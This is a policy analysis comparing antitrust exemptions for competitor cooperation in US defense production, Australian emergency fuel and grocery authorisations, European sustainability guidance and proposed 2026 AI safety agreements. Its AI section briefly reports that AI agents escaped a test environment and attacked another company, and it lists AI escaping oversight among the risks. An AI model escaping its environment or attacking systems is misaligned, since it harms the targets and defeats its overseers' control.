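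Preparations were slow. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant defense secretary for industrial base policy, said he had been working since around September to launch an agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reports nine months of preparation. After that, the Defense Department had authority to organize an agreement, but the companies still had to negotiate one. The statutory waiting periods explain only a few weeks of the delay, so most of it must have come from planning and decisions inside the government.

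A separate 1975 law set up a similar procedure for companies that carry out international plans for energy emergencies. According to OpenJurist's *International voluntary agreements*, the law requires rules approved by the Attorney General after consultation with the FTC and the Secretary of State.

Critics think the government now uses the Defense Production Act for almost anything. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries by widening the meaning of national defense. In October 2026 the government used the Act to put money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026) and said it would fund more oil refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production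 Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). Neither project depended on Section 708, but both show that a national defense finding is not much of an obstacle. For agreements between competitors, the Attorney General's finding in the last step is the more serious check.

### Australia's one-day approvals in 2020

During the pandemic, the Justice Department promised to answer firms within seven days, but its answers only indicated whether it intended to take enforcement action. In Australia, firms could get immunity even faster, because the ACCC may grant interim approval before it has assessed the full application.

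The Australian Institute of Petroleum, which represents the country's largest oil companies, applied on April 2, 2020, for permission to coordinate fuel supplies. According to ACCC (2020), the ACCC granted interim approval the next day. It opened public consultation on April 14, replaced the interim approval with a new one on May 20, and published a draft decision in July and a final one on September 10. The final authorisation let the companies coordinate fuel delivery, processing and storage, according to the ACCC's *Oil companies authorised to cooperate to secure fuel supplies during COVID-19*. It took effect on October 2 and lasted six months, according to Energy News Bulletin.

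Outsiders could therefore comment only after the companies had been cooperating for 11 days. The companies had immunity under interim approvals, which the ACCC granted without a full review, for 182 days in all, about as long as under the final authorisation.

The ACCC also accepted vaguer applications than usual. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2020) observed that the ACCC would authorise broadly described conduct if the firms told it about each agreement they made and answered its questions. This was sensible because firms in the first week of an emergency don't know what they will need to do, but it only works if officials read the notices as they come in.

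The ACCC limited cooperation between supermarkets by putting officials in the discussions. The Department of Home Affairs ran a taskforce of government departments, supermarkets and suppliers, with the ACCC as a member. The interim approval covered only agreements that resulted from the taskforce's recommendations, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Supermarkets to work together to ensure grocery supply*. It applied to the four main grocery groups, Coles, Woolworths, Aldi and Metcash, and to any other grocery retailer that wanted to join. Any firm could opt out of a particular arrangement. The ACCC later let the supermarkets continue cooperating but still did not allow them to coordinate prices, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC authorises continued supermarket cooperation*.

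### The 2026 fuel shortage

Fuel companies needed the same kind of permission again in March 2026, after war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. The Australian Institute of Petroleum applied on behalf of Ampol, BP, Mobil and Viva Energy. The ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) dates the application to March 19, but the agency's media release dates it to late on March 18. The ACCC granted interim approval on March 20.

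On March 19 the ACCC had also announced that it was investigating the same four companies over alleged anticompetitive conduct. It does not usually announce investigations, but its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said this one was significant enough to justify an exception, according to Inside Retail's *ACCC unusually divulges probe into fuel retailers due to its ‘significance’*. The investigation was at a preliminary stage. In its *AIP Statement on ACCC Investigation into Regional Diesel Supply* (2026), the Australian Institute of Petroleum, an industry body, called it "an unwelcome distraction" from getting diesel to the regions.

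The two decisions were consistent, since the approval covered future cooperation on supply and gave no protection for earlier conduct. The companies had not asked to discuss prices, and the approval did not allow it. The ACCC still saw a "real risk of harm to competition", so it attached conditions to protect independent distributors, and the companies had to follow government directions on supplying them. A ban on discussing prices would not have been enough, because in a shortage the large companies could squeeze out rivals by agreeing on who got fuel first.

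The ACCC also began reporting fuel prices weekly instead of quarterly, and covering more than 190 regional locations. In the five largest cities, average petrol prices reached 234.1 Australian cents a liter on March 18, up 14.4 cents in a week, and diesel rose 35.4 cents to 275.7. These increases came before the approval, so it didn't cause them. They give officials a baseline for judging later prices, but an imperfect one because world prices were also rising quickly.

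The companies asked for a final authorisation lasting 12 months, and the ACCC invited comments until April 14, according to its *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of March 27. Meanwhile, the ACCC could review the interim approval at any time.

### The Australian emergency law of May 2026

The government then introduced a bill in Parliament on May 13, seeking a broader power. The official register dates the resulting *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026* (2026) to May 26.

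Under the new law the ACCC can act once the government has declared a national emergency, or once the Treasurer has declared exceptional circumstances that are causing or would cause significant harm to the economy or consumers. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the Treasurer's declaration can last six months and be extended any number of times, by up to three months each time. The ACCC can then authorise particular firms that apply, or issue a class exemption. Its approvals end no later than the declaration does, and it can revoke them earlier.

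Opposition senators questioned the need for the law. Senator Canavan pointed out that the existing process could work "within 24 hours", and several colleagues made the same argument. The fuel companies' applications of 2020 and 2026 show that they were right about speed. The ACCC (2026) nevertheless welcomed the law as a faster, streamlined process. A class exemption does save time when many firms need protection, because none of them has to apply.

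The larger change was to the test for approval. The emergency rule that the new law replaced required the ACCC to be satisfied that the conduct would help in the emergency and that its benefits to the public would outweigh its harms. Now the ACCC need only be satisfied that the conduct would help, or would be likely to. It must take benefits and harms into account, but it may approve conduct whose harms outweigh its benefits.

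The law also allows more secrecy. The ACCC can keep an authorisation off its public register until seven business days after the declaration ends. If it authorises a plan at the start of a six-month declaration, customers may not learn of it for more than six months, or longer if the Treasurer extends the declaration. The government argued that early disclosure may harm the public during an economic shock. Disclosing a plan to move the last stocks of diesel, for example, could make customers rush to fill their tanks, but that is a weak reason to keep every plan secret for as long as the law permits.

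The ACCC can also backdate approvals to as early as April 1, 2026. Suppose two wholesalers agreed in April to stop supplying certain petrol stations, and the ACCC authorised the agreement in June with effect from April 1. A station owner who could have sued in May would probably no longer be able to. Australian law protects people from such retrospective harm by class exemptions, but not by authorisations for particular firms. One senator claimed that the government had backdated the law to hide profiteering. That can't be right, at least for the conduct that the ACCC was already investigating on March 19, because approvals cannot cover conduct before April 1.

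The Senate rejected proposals to remove the backdating, to end the new powers in July 2026, and to send the bill to a committee. It accepted an amendment from the Greens that lets Parliament cancel a class exemption. The government has since used the law to make a class exemption for disruptions to global supply chains. The exemption was in force by September 9, when the Federal Register of Legislation recorded the *Competition and Consumer (Exceptional Circumstances Class Exemption—Global Supply Chain Disruptions) Amendment* (2026).

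### Speed and safeguards compared

| Case | Started | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian fuel companies, interim approval | April 2, 2020 | April 3, 2020 | 1 day |
| Same application, final decision | April 2, 2020 | September 10, 2020 | 161 days |
| Australian fuel companies, interim approval | March 18 or 19, 2026 | March 20, 2026 | 1 or 2 days |
| US munitions makers, presidential finding under Section 708 | About September 2025 | June 11, 2026 | About 9 months |

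The munitions case is not fully comparable to the others, because nobody had applied for anything and the Defense Department chose its own pace. But the comparison does show what can delay the American process. An Australian company can start the process on the day it sees a problem, whereas an American company has to persuade an official to start it, and that official then needs the Attorney General's permission before talking to the industry.

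The slower system has stronger safeguards during the cooperation itself, as a comparison of the main ones shows.

| | Section 708 | Supermarkets, 2020 | Fuel companies, 2026 | Australia's new emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' role | A federal employee at every meeting | Taskforce that included the ACCC | Directions on supplying independents | Set by the ACCC case by case |
| Agreements on price | Not excluded by the law | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded by the law |
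| End of protection | Five years, renewable | Replaced by a final decision | Reviewable at any time; 12 months requested | With the declaration, at the latest |
| Public record | Transcripts and records, except secret or confidential parts | Reasons on the register | Application and decision on the register | Can stay off the register until the declaration is over |

The ban on discussing prices is the simplest of these safeguards to write down, but a regulator who isn't at the meeting can't easily tell whether companies obey it. A federal employee who attends can hear what they say, and the transcripts and minutes let the Justice Department check later. This supervision takes staff time for as long as the agreement lasts, and the government can find that time more easily for one industry in a war than for many industries in a pandemic.

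The 2020 fuel authorisation ran for six months, so the companies had to justify their cooperation again if they wanted to continue it. A five-year term suits a standing agreement that the government activates when it needs ships, but a temporary arrangement with that term would outlast most emergencies unless an official remembered to end it.

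## Informal clearance of sustainability agreements in Europe, 2020 to 2026

Since notification ended in 2004, companies in most of Europe have been unable to get binding approval for joint environmental measures. From 2020, competition authorities in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the EU offered individual firms informal guidance. Like the old comfort letters, this guidance does not bind courts, but it removes most of the risk of a fine from the authority that gives it.

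### Why firms wanted an answer

A company that pays for cleaner production on its own may lose customers to rivals that do not. Competitors can avoid this by switching together, but the switch often raises prices or takes a cheap product off the market, and agreements that do either may break competition law. According to Regulating for Globalization's *ACM Guidelines on Competition Law and Sustainability* (2020), fear of fines had stopped many such plans.

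Martijn Snoep, chairman of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), agreed. In *Competition & Sustainability*, a presentation to a United Nations trade body, he cited research showing that companies held back for fear of competition law, and argued that firms needed individual answers as well as general guidance. In another speech, *Keynote speech Martijn Snoep voor IBA Annual Competition Conference*, he wondered whether the authorities themselves had caused this fear or whether cautious or "fearmongering" lawyers had.

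### Benefits that go to people who do not pay

One of the EU's four exemption conditions is that consumers receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits. The European Commission has read this to mean that the benefits to the product's buyers must at least offset the harm the restriction does to them. This is hard for many environmental agreements to meet, because the buyers pay for an improvement that benefits everyone. Lawyers call the benefits to people other than the buyers out-of-market benefits.

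Suppose tire makers agree to stop selling a tire that sheds plastic into rivers. A million car owners each pay €8 more a year for the replacement, or €8 million in total. The cleaner rivers are worth €20 million a year, spread evenly over ten million residents, so the car owners receive €2 million of it. Suppose also that each car owner would willingly pay €7 a year for the new tires' benefits to other people. Whether the benefits exceed the €8 million cost depends on which benefits the authority counts.

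| Approach | Benefits that count | Cost to buyers | Are buyers' losses covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' own direct gains only | €2 million | €8 million | No |
| Buyers' direct gains, plus what they would pay to help others | €9 million | €8 million | Yes |
| Gains to the whole of society | €20 million | €8 million | Yes |

In July 2020 the ACM published draft guidelines under which agreements that reduce environmental damage would not have to compensate buyers fully. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch Competition Authority Offers More Leeway for Environmental Sustainability Initiatives* (2020) pointed out that this departed from the Commission's principle of full compensation. The ACM revised the draft in January 2021. That April, Snoep's *Sustainability and Cooperation* (2021) defended counting the benefits to all of society when an agreement also helped to meet Europe's climate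 goals.

Lexgo's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation* explains that, under its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts benefits outside the market only to the extent that buyers themselves value them, for example by being willing to pay more for a product that does not cause deforestation. This keeps the test tied to the people who pay, but it is hard to apply because firms must measure what buyers would pay for something they cannot yet buy. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

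The ACM adopted its final policy in October 2023. According to the Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Sustainability and Competition*, the policy follows the Commission's guidelines but adds two situations in which the ACM declines to act. In one, firms agree to obey a binding national or European rule that the government does not fully enforce. In the other, they agree on an efficient way to reduce environmental damage without fully compensating buyers. The ACM will drop an investigation in either situation if the agreement is plausibly necessary, its benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm, buyers get an appreciable share of those benefits, and enough competition remains. The tire makers might therefore avoid a Dutch investigation even if their customers were unwilling to pay anything to help others. The law has not changed, so the agreement could still be illegal.

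### Shell, TotalEnergies and carbon storage

The ACM issued its most substantial opinion in June 2022, on a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to store carbon dioxide from Dutch industry in empty gas fields under the North Sea, as part of a larger project called Aramis. The two companies planned to sell storage jointly at a common price until customers had filled about 20 percent of a new pipeline's capacity. They would make no collective agreements on the other 80 percent.

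Competitors who set a joint price rarely get an exemption. In *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2*, the ACM accepted that the companies' plan to do so restricted competition slightly. But it found that neither company could have achieved the same result alone, because the pipeline needed large early investments in a market that did not yet exist. The ACM concluded that the gains to customers and society exceeded the harm, relying heavily on the fact that the companies would still compete for most of the capacity. It also considered the project's contribution to the Paris climate agreement, as its draft guidelines then proposed.

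The letter protects the companies from sanctions if the Dutch authority later finds a problem, according to *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability* (Hirst, 2022), which describes the advice as critical to the venture. More than 20 companies wanted storage, and their demand exceeded the 5 million tonnes a year on offer, so the sellers ranked applicants using a procedure that Aramis (2023) described as non-discriminatory.

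In April 2025 Shell and TotalEnergies withdrew from investing in the Aramis pipeline, a decision separate from their role in the storage fields. The Dutch government committed €639 million to keep the project going, according to OE Digital's *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out*. The ACM had been right that the project needed support, but permission to set a joint price was not enough.

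### The routine Dutch opinions

Most Dutch requests raised easier questions. In 2022 the ACM accepted a plan by soft-drink suppliers to stop using plastic handles and another by garden centers to curb illegal pesticides, according to FIDE (2023), a report for a European law association. From October 2023 to July 2026 the ACM published 11 opinions on sustainability plans, about one every three months, counting each case on its list once. They cover waste collectors, online shops, coffee capsules, banks' sustainability reports, asphalt, natural stone, metals, pallets for bricks, thrift stores, shipbuilding and a study of clothing returns.

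None of the 11 headlines is about a refusal, but the list leaves out any requests that firms withdrew, and some firms changed their plans first. ACM wrote in the January 2021 draft of its *Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that many plans sent to it complied with competition law, "sometimes after minor adjustments".

The waste collectors agreed to offer every new business customer a contract under which at least two kinds of waste, such as food and general rubbish, were separated. Dutch law already required most of those customers to separate their waste. The ACM thought the effect on the few who were not required to would be negligible.

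The asphalt producers wanted to switch to a process that uses less heat and so emits less carbon dioxide. Joining the initiative is voluntary, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024* (2025). The metals companies, which received their opinion in November 2025, had a harder problem with information because they planned to share details of their production sites and the steps they would take to make their supply chains more responsible. Under the safeguards listed in Mondaq's *Dutch Competition Authority Issues Positive Guidance on Sustainability Collaboration*, participants see one another's plans only in combined form, and someone monitors the meetings to stop any talk of wages or costs.

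### Britain's open door

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found that businesses wanted more clarity about joint environmental plans, according to Circular Online's *CMA publishes guidance on how firms can make sustainability agreements* (2023). On October 12, 2023, it published its Green Agreements Guidance and invited firms to bring it their plans under what it calls an open-door policy. The CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers when an agreement combats climate change, but for other environmental agreements it applies the stricter rule that the buyers themselves must benefit enough.

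If a firm discusses its plan with the CMA, and the CMA raises no concerns or the firm resolves them, the CMA promises not to fine the parties or try to disqualify their directors, as Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* explains. Both promises depend on the firm having disclosed all relevant information.

The CMA's first opinion, dated November 21, 2023, concerned the Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses an ethical label for food. Participating supermarkets would commit for three to five years to buy extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa from a selected pool of growers, so that the growers could afford to invest in cleaner farming. In *Fairtrade Shared Impact Initiative* (2023), the CMA saw little risk because the extra purchases would come to less than 15 percent of UK banana imports, less than 10 percent of cocoa and less than 5 percent of coffee.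 Each supermarket would also set its own shelf prices and would not tell the others how much it planned to buy above the minimum.

The CMA relied on Fairtrade's figures and did not check them with growers or other buyers. It also removed the supermarkets' names from the public version, which limits how well outsiders can test its reasoning. The CMA said that its assurance would no longer apply if the scheme grew to cover a material part of the market, so the scheme would then need another opinion from the CMA.

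### A qualified opinion for WWF

The CMA had more doubts about a plan from the conservation charity WWF-UK. In 2022, five supermarkets had each promised that suppliers responsible for at least half of the emissions from its purchases would set net-zero targets. WWF-UK proposed raising the share to 80 percent and having the supermarkets agree to reward suppliers that set targets, for example with better payment terms, and to penalize those that did not, perhaps by dropping their products. The participating chains sold about 60 percent of the UK's groceries.

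In *WWF Basket* (2024), the CMA thought the risk of significant harm was low but could not rule out some harm to competition or consumers. Suppliers might face higher costs and pass them on, and some might leave markets that already had few suppliers. The CMA did not know which suppliers or products the plan would affect, because each supermarket would choose its own. It therefore considered the benefits, which it had not needed to do for Fairtrade.

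If the plan covered 60 percent of food supply chains, it might cut emissions by about 7 million tonnes a year by 2030, worth between £1.1 billion and £3.3 billion a year. The CMA warned that the real figure was probably lower, because some suppliers would miss their targets and others would have cut their emissions anyway. It had no comparable estimate of the costs. The nearest figure it cited was £0.7 billion a year for moving UK farming and land use to net zero by 2050, and it did not estimate how much of that the plan would cause. It concluded only that the plan "could be capable" of meeting the exemption conditions, and that it did not expect to take action.

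WWF-UK applied to the CMA on March 29, 2023, and received an opinion on March 19, 2024, 356 days later. The charity took 79 of those days to answer one request for information. The CMA had also not finished its guidance when WWF-UK applied. It gave its opinion 159 days after publishing the guidance, which is close to the six months that Australian officials have for a full authorisation.

The CMA did not consult suppliers, although they would bear most of the cost. It called its review "light touch" and told WWF-UK and the supermarkets to listen to suppliers and return to the CMA if any produced credible evidence of significant harm. It did speak to the Groceries Code Adjudicator, who polices how large supermarkets treat suppliers. The adjudicator said that a supplier that had invested to meet the targets might deserve longer notice before a supermarket dropped it. This conversation gave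 suppliers some protection but did not replace consulting them. Nobody in the process had a reason to argue against the plan, which is the main weakness of an opinion based on the applicant's own account.

### The Commission's safe harbor and its first letters

The European Commission devoted a chapter of its June 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors to sustainability. According to *Sustainability Agreements in the EU* (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, 2023), the Commission accepted that such cooperation can fix market failures that regulation does not fully correct. The EU ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to agreements that only ensure compliance with sufficiently precise rules in a binding international treaty.

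The chapter contains a safe harbor for joint environmental standards that meet six conditions. Any interested competitor must be able to take part in setting the standard, and nobody may force outsiders to adopt it. Participants must remain free to go further than the standard requires, and may exchange sensitive information only as far as necessary for the standard. Firms that did not take part must be able to use the standard on fair terms. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants must hold no more than 20 percent of any affected market. An agreement covering the whole Dutch asphalt industry could therefore qualify if it did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The ACM applied these criteria in the asphalt case, according to Hogan Lovells.

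Firms can ask the Commission for an informal letter about a plan that the guidelines do not settle. The Commission relaxed its conditions for these letters in 2022, after the ACM had urged it to, but then took nearly three years to issue the first ones (Arnold & Porter, *First Informal Guidance Letters On Sustainability-Related Agreements*, 2025). One, dated July 9, 2025, went to APM Terminals and other port operators that wanted to speed up the change from diesel to electric equipment for moving containers (Squire Patton Boggs, *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance On A Sustainability Agreement*). The Commission started more slowly than the Dutch, but by December 2025 the law firm De Brauw thought it was catching up with the national authorities (*Antitrust and ESG*, 2025).

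Since 2021 EU law has separately exempted agreements among farmers, or between farmers and their buyers, that apply environmental or animal-welfare standards above the legal minimum, if the restrictions on competition are indispensable. Farmers can ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of a complete request. National authorities also give advice. In 2024 the ACM let a Dutch certification body introduce a sustainability fee for farmers who produce under its label, according to Mondaq's *Global Regulators Diverge on Antitrust Treatment of Sustainability Initiatives*. Outside farming, a common fee for competing producers would look much more like price-fixing.

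### What the letters leave open

Suppliers and customers can still sue for damages over an agreement that has a favorable letter. Lexgo warns that the Commission may also pursue an agreement that the ACM has accepted. That risk is realistic because, under the Schenker ruling of 2013, the ACM's assurance would not excuse the companies. A letter gives the least protection to agreements that depend on the extra Dutch leniency, even though they need one most.

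Sceptics also doubt the letters made much difference. The lawyers writing for Wolters Kluwer in October 2023 thought most of the plans approved by then would have been legal without any new policy, and they accused the authorities of "a bit of 'greenwashing'". Snoep himself said he did not expect more ground-breaking cases and that many green plans fail for other reasons. He added that one advantage was that businesses could no longer blame competition law.

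The published cases mostly support the sceptics. Apart from Shell and TotalEnergies, few of the firms had a plan that clearly restricted competition, so few needed an exemption. But a firm can abandon a legal plan because its lawyers are nervous, and a short letter is an easy way to prevent that. As with American business review letters, the published reasoning also helps firms that never apply. In *Informal guidance for WWF-UK on sustainable collaboration*, a survey by the law firm Linklaters, sustainability professionals and advisers thought the UK guidance had made them more confident. However, nobody has counted the agreements that would not exist without it.

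The more serious criticism is that an environmental project can give competitors an opportunity to form a cartel. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315 million for a price cartel in laundry detergent that had started during a joint effort to make detergents greener. A letter would not have protected them, because no authority would have approved the talks about prices. But an authority that checks neither the applicant's facts nor the later meetings would also have missed the cartel, so the safeguards in the metals case matter more than the letter itself. Authorities can also review a plan once it is running. In February 2025 the ACM published an impact assessment of a sustainability initiative in garden retail, the sector where it had accepted the garden centers' pesticide plan in 2022.

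## Proposals for AI safety agreements, 2023 to December 2026

AI developers, like the European firms with joint environmental plans, say they want to know which forms of cooperation are legal. In June 2023 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. A month later it joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research.

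In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work until everyone met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Each developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure, developers could promise one another to pause, they could share one auditor and all pause if any model failed, or a law could require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett named antitrust law as a main obstacle.

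The obstacle affects some of the four more than others. A developer that pauses by its own decision has made no agreement, and one that pauses because a statute requires it does not need one. The legal risk arises when developers promise one another to pause, and it remains even if an auditor decides when the promise applies.

### Amodei's request and the replies

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident in his essay of September 12, in which he proposed three steps, according to Holland & Knight. The first, placing outside evaluators inside each company, needs no cooperation between rivals. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would have to pass set safety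 tests before its developer went further. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The third step was coordination with nondemocratic governments.

Officials replied within days. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large developers wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that on September 17 he offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern and said that none had asked for one. He was considering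 whether to update the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats to cover AI. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by October 7 AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Two officials from the previous administration saw no need for a new law. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products.

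OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and compared this to the way airlines help one another with safety. On that view, the current talks are ordinary safety work and need no waiver. This is compatible with Amodei's request, because he wanted the waiver for joint limits on development, and companies can discuss risks without agreeing to limits.

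Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also doubted the request, fearing it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The effect depends on what the labs agree to. If three leading labs hold back only their most capable models, smaller rivals gain time to catch up. But smaller companies are worse off if the labs also write common standards that are expensive to meet, and regulators or customers then expect everyone to meet them.

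Outside the government, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao were the most hostile to the request. Their *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called it a ruse and argued that companies could hold structured safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E also thought the debate understated what labs can already do. He wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

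Anthropic has not turned the waiver into a bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a federal AI safety bill drafted by the company leaked in October and drew a backlash. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to write them as policy. The blogger thezvi reproduced Cimino's statement and argued against the draft in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards. Such an order would bind each developer separately, so developers would need no antitrust protection to obey it.

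### The bill of July 2026

The only proposal with a full legal text for agreements between developers was the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House), from Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would create an antitrust exemption without requiring agency approval.

The exemption covers cooperation about six kinds of risk. AI might:

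- be stolen, copied or used by a hostile country, or by a company it controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- escape oversight, so that its developer or the authorities could no longer properly monitor it, restrict it or shut it down;
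- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

This list covers security fairly broadly but other subjects only narrowly. Developers could not use it for an agreement to protect children from chatbots or to reduce job losses.

**Sharing information.** Under the bill, companies may exchange information or help one another with a listed risk without filing anything. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of studying, preventing or reducing the risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. This part of the exemption does not permit fixing prices, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting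 or exchanging price or cost information.

**Delaying or limiting AI.** Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce a listed risk. Before they begin, they must send written notice to the assistant attorney general in charge of the Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for an answer. The bill does not require them to send the agreement itself, give an end date or report on progress, and the notice requirements are the same however long the restriction lasts.

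The ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to sharing information, so the exclusive-purpose test is the only safeguard for a pause. The text also does not restrict companies to limiting their own AI. Three cloud providers could give notice that they will refuse computing power for a fourth company's training run because they consider it dangerous, and if they could prove that purpose, their boycott would be exempt.

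A company that relies on the AI bill's exemption must prove that it probably acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. Section 708 puts a similar burden on companies, but only after officials have approved and supervised the agreement. Under the AI bill, a judge might be the first official to examine the companies' reasons, perhaps years later.

The outcome of this test is hard to predict because motives are usually mixed. Suppose a lab agrees to a pause when its new model is a month behind schedule, and an executive writes to a colleague that the delay is good for safety and will also let them catch up. A court would have to decide whether the commercial reason was an insubstantial part of the agreement or one of its purposes. If the lab lost, it would face the usual treble damages, because the bill does not reduce them.

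**Keeping notices secret.** The public could not obtain the notices under freedom-of-information law, and the information in them could be used only for the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. This secrecy would protect details of dangerous capabilities, but customers, smaller developers and state attorneys general might never learn that a pause exists. Read literally, the rule might even stop a lab in a private suit from showing the court its own notice, which it would need to do to prove that it had filed one. A judge would probably read the rule as binding only the government, but the sponsors could easily fix the wording.

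The Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block the injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, if three American labs pause and a Chinese developer overtakes them, the government could argue that the pause has increased those risks.

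The second ground concerns safety, not competition. If the companies prove their purpose and the pause does reduce risk, the Attorney General cannot stop it, however much it harms customers. By contrast, the Federal Maritime Commission's test for shipping agreements concerns only competition. The AI bill also requires antitrust lawyers to judge safety, in a department that is reluctant to supervise AI. In December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance on how companies use AI and said that it would not be a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

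There is also some doubt about who would read the notices. Woodward took direct control of the Antitrust Division in June without Senate consultation, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, and he does not hold the post the bill names.

### The cybersecurity act as a model

Schiff and Banks took much of their wording from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack (such as the address of a hostile server), defensive measures, and help with preventing or investigating threats. No agency has to approve an exchange beforehand, so if somebody sues the companies, a court decides whether the exchange was for cybersecurity.

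| | Cybersecurity act of 2015 | AI bill, sharing information | AI bill, delaying or limiting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | None | None | Written notice beforehand |
| Conduct covered | Exchanging threat data and related help | Exchanging information and help on six risks | Agreements to restrict AI work or products |
| Price-fixing, market division and boycotts | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned |
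| Talks about future competitive plans | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned | Often unavoidable |
| End date | Yes, which Congress has had to extend | None | None |

The lack of a gatekeeper suits the sharing of cyber threat information because that information has little commercial value. A bank that tells another bank which server attacked it reveals nothing about its mortgage rates, but a lab that tells a rival when it will release its next model reveals something competitors normally try hard to keep secret. The sponsors had to drop the 2015 act's ban on discussing future competitive plans because labs cannot arrange a pause without discussing them. They required notice for pauses but not for information sharing, where the ban no longer applied either, so two labs could exchange release plans without filing anything if they could later show that security was the reason.

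The bill also uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws consistent with the federal ones. The bill adds that laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". This seems meant to cover as many state laws as possible, but a state attorney general could argue that a stricter state law does conflict and so remains enforceable.

### Amendment 6561 and the defense bill

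On July 13, 2026, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar text as amendment 6561 to S. 4784, the Senate's annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The separate bill protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit AI, whereas the amendment, as printed in that day's Congressional Record, protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay.

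A judge could read the amendment as protecting the talks but not any resulting agreement. Its sponsors probably meant to protect both, since it requires companies to notify the government of a "proposed coordinated delay or limitation", which would be odd if the delay itself stayed illegal. But courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a lab's lawyers would much prefer the bill's wording.

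The other differences are smaller. Under the amendment, the notice goes to the Attorney General, and self-improving AI counts if it creates a "reasonable" risk of harm, while the bill requires a "substantial" risk. The amendment also counts disruption that harms national economic security. The bill does not, but it counts copying a model by "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

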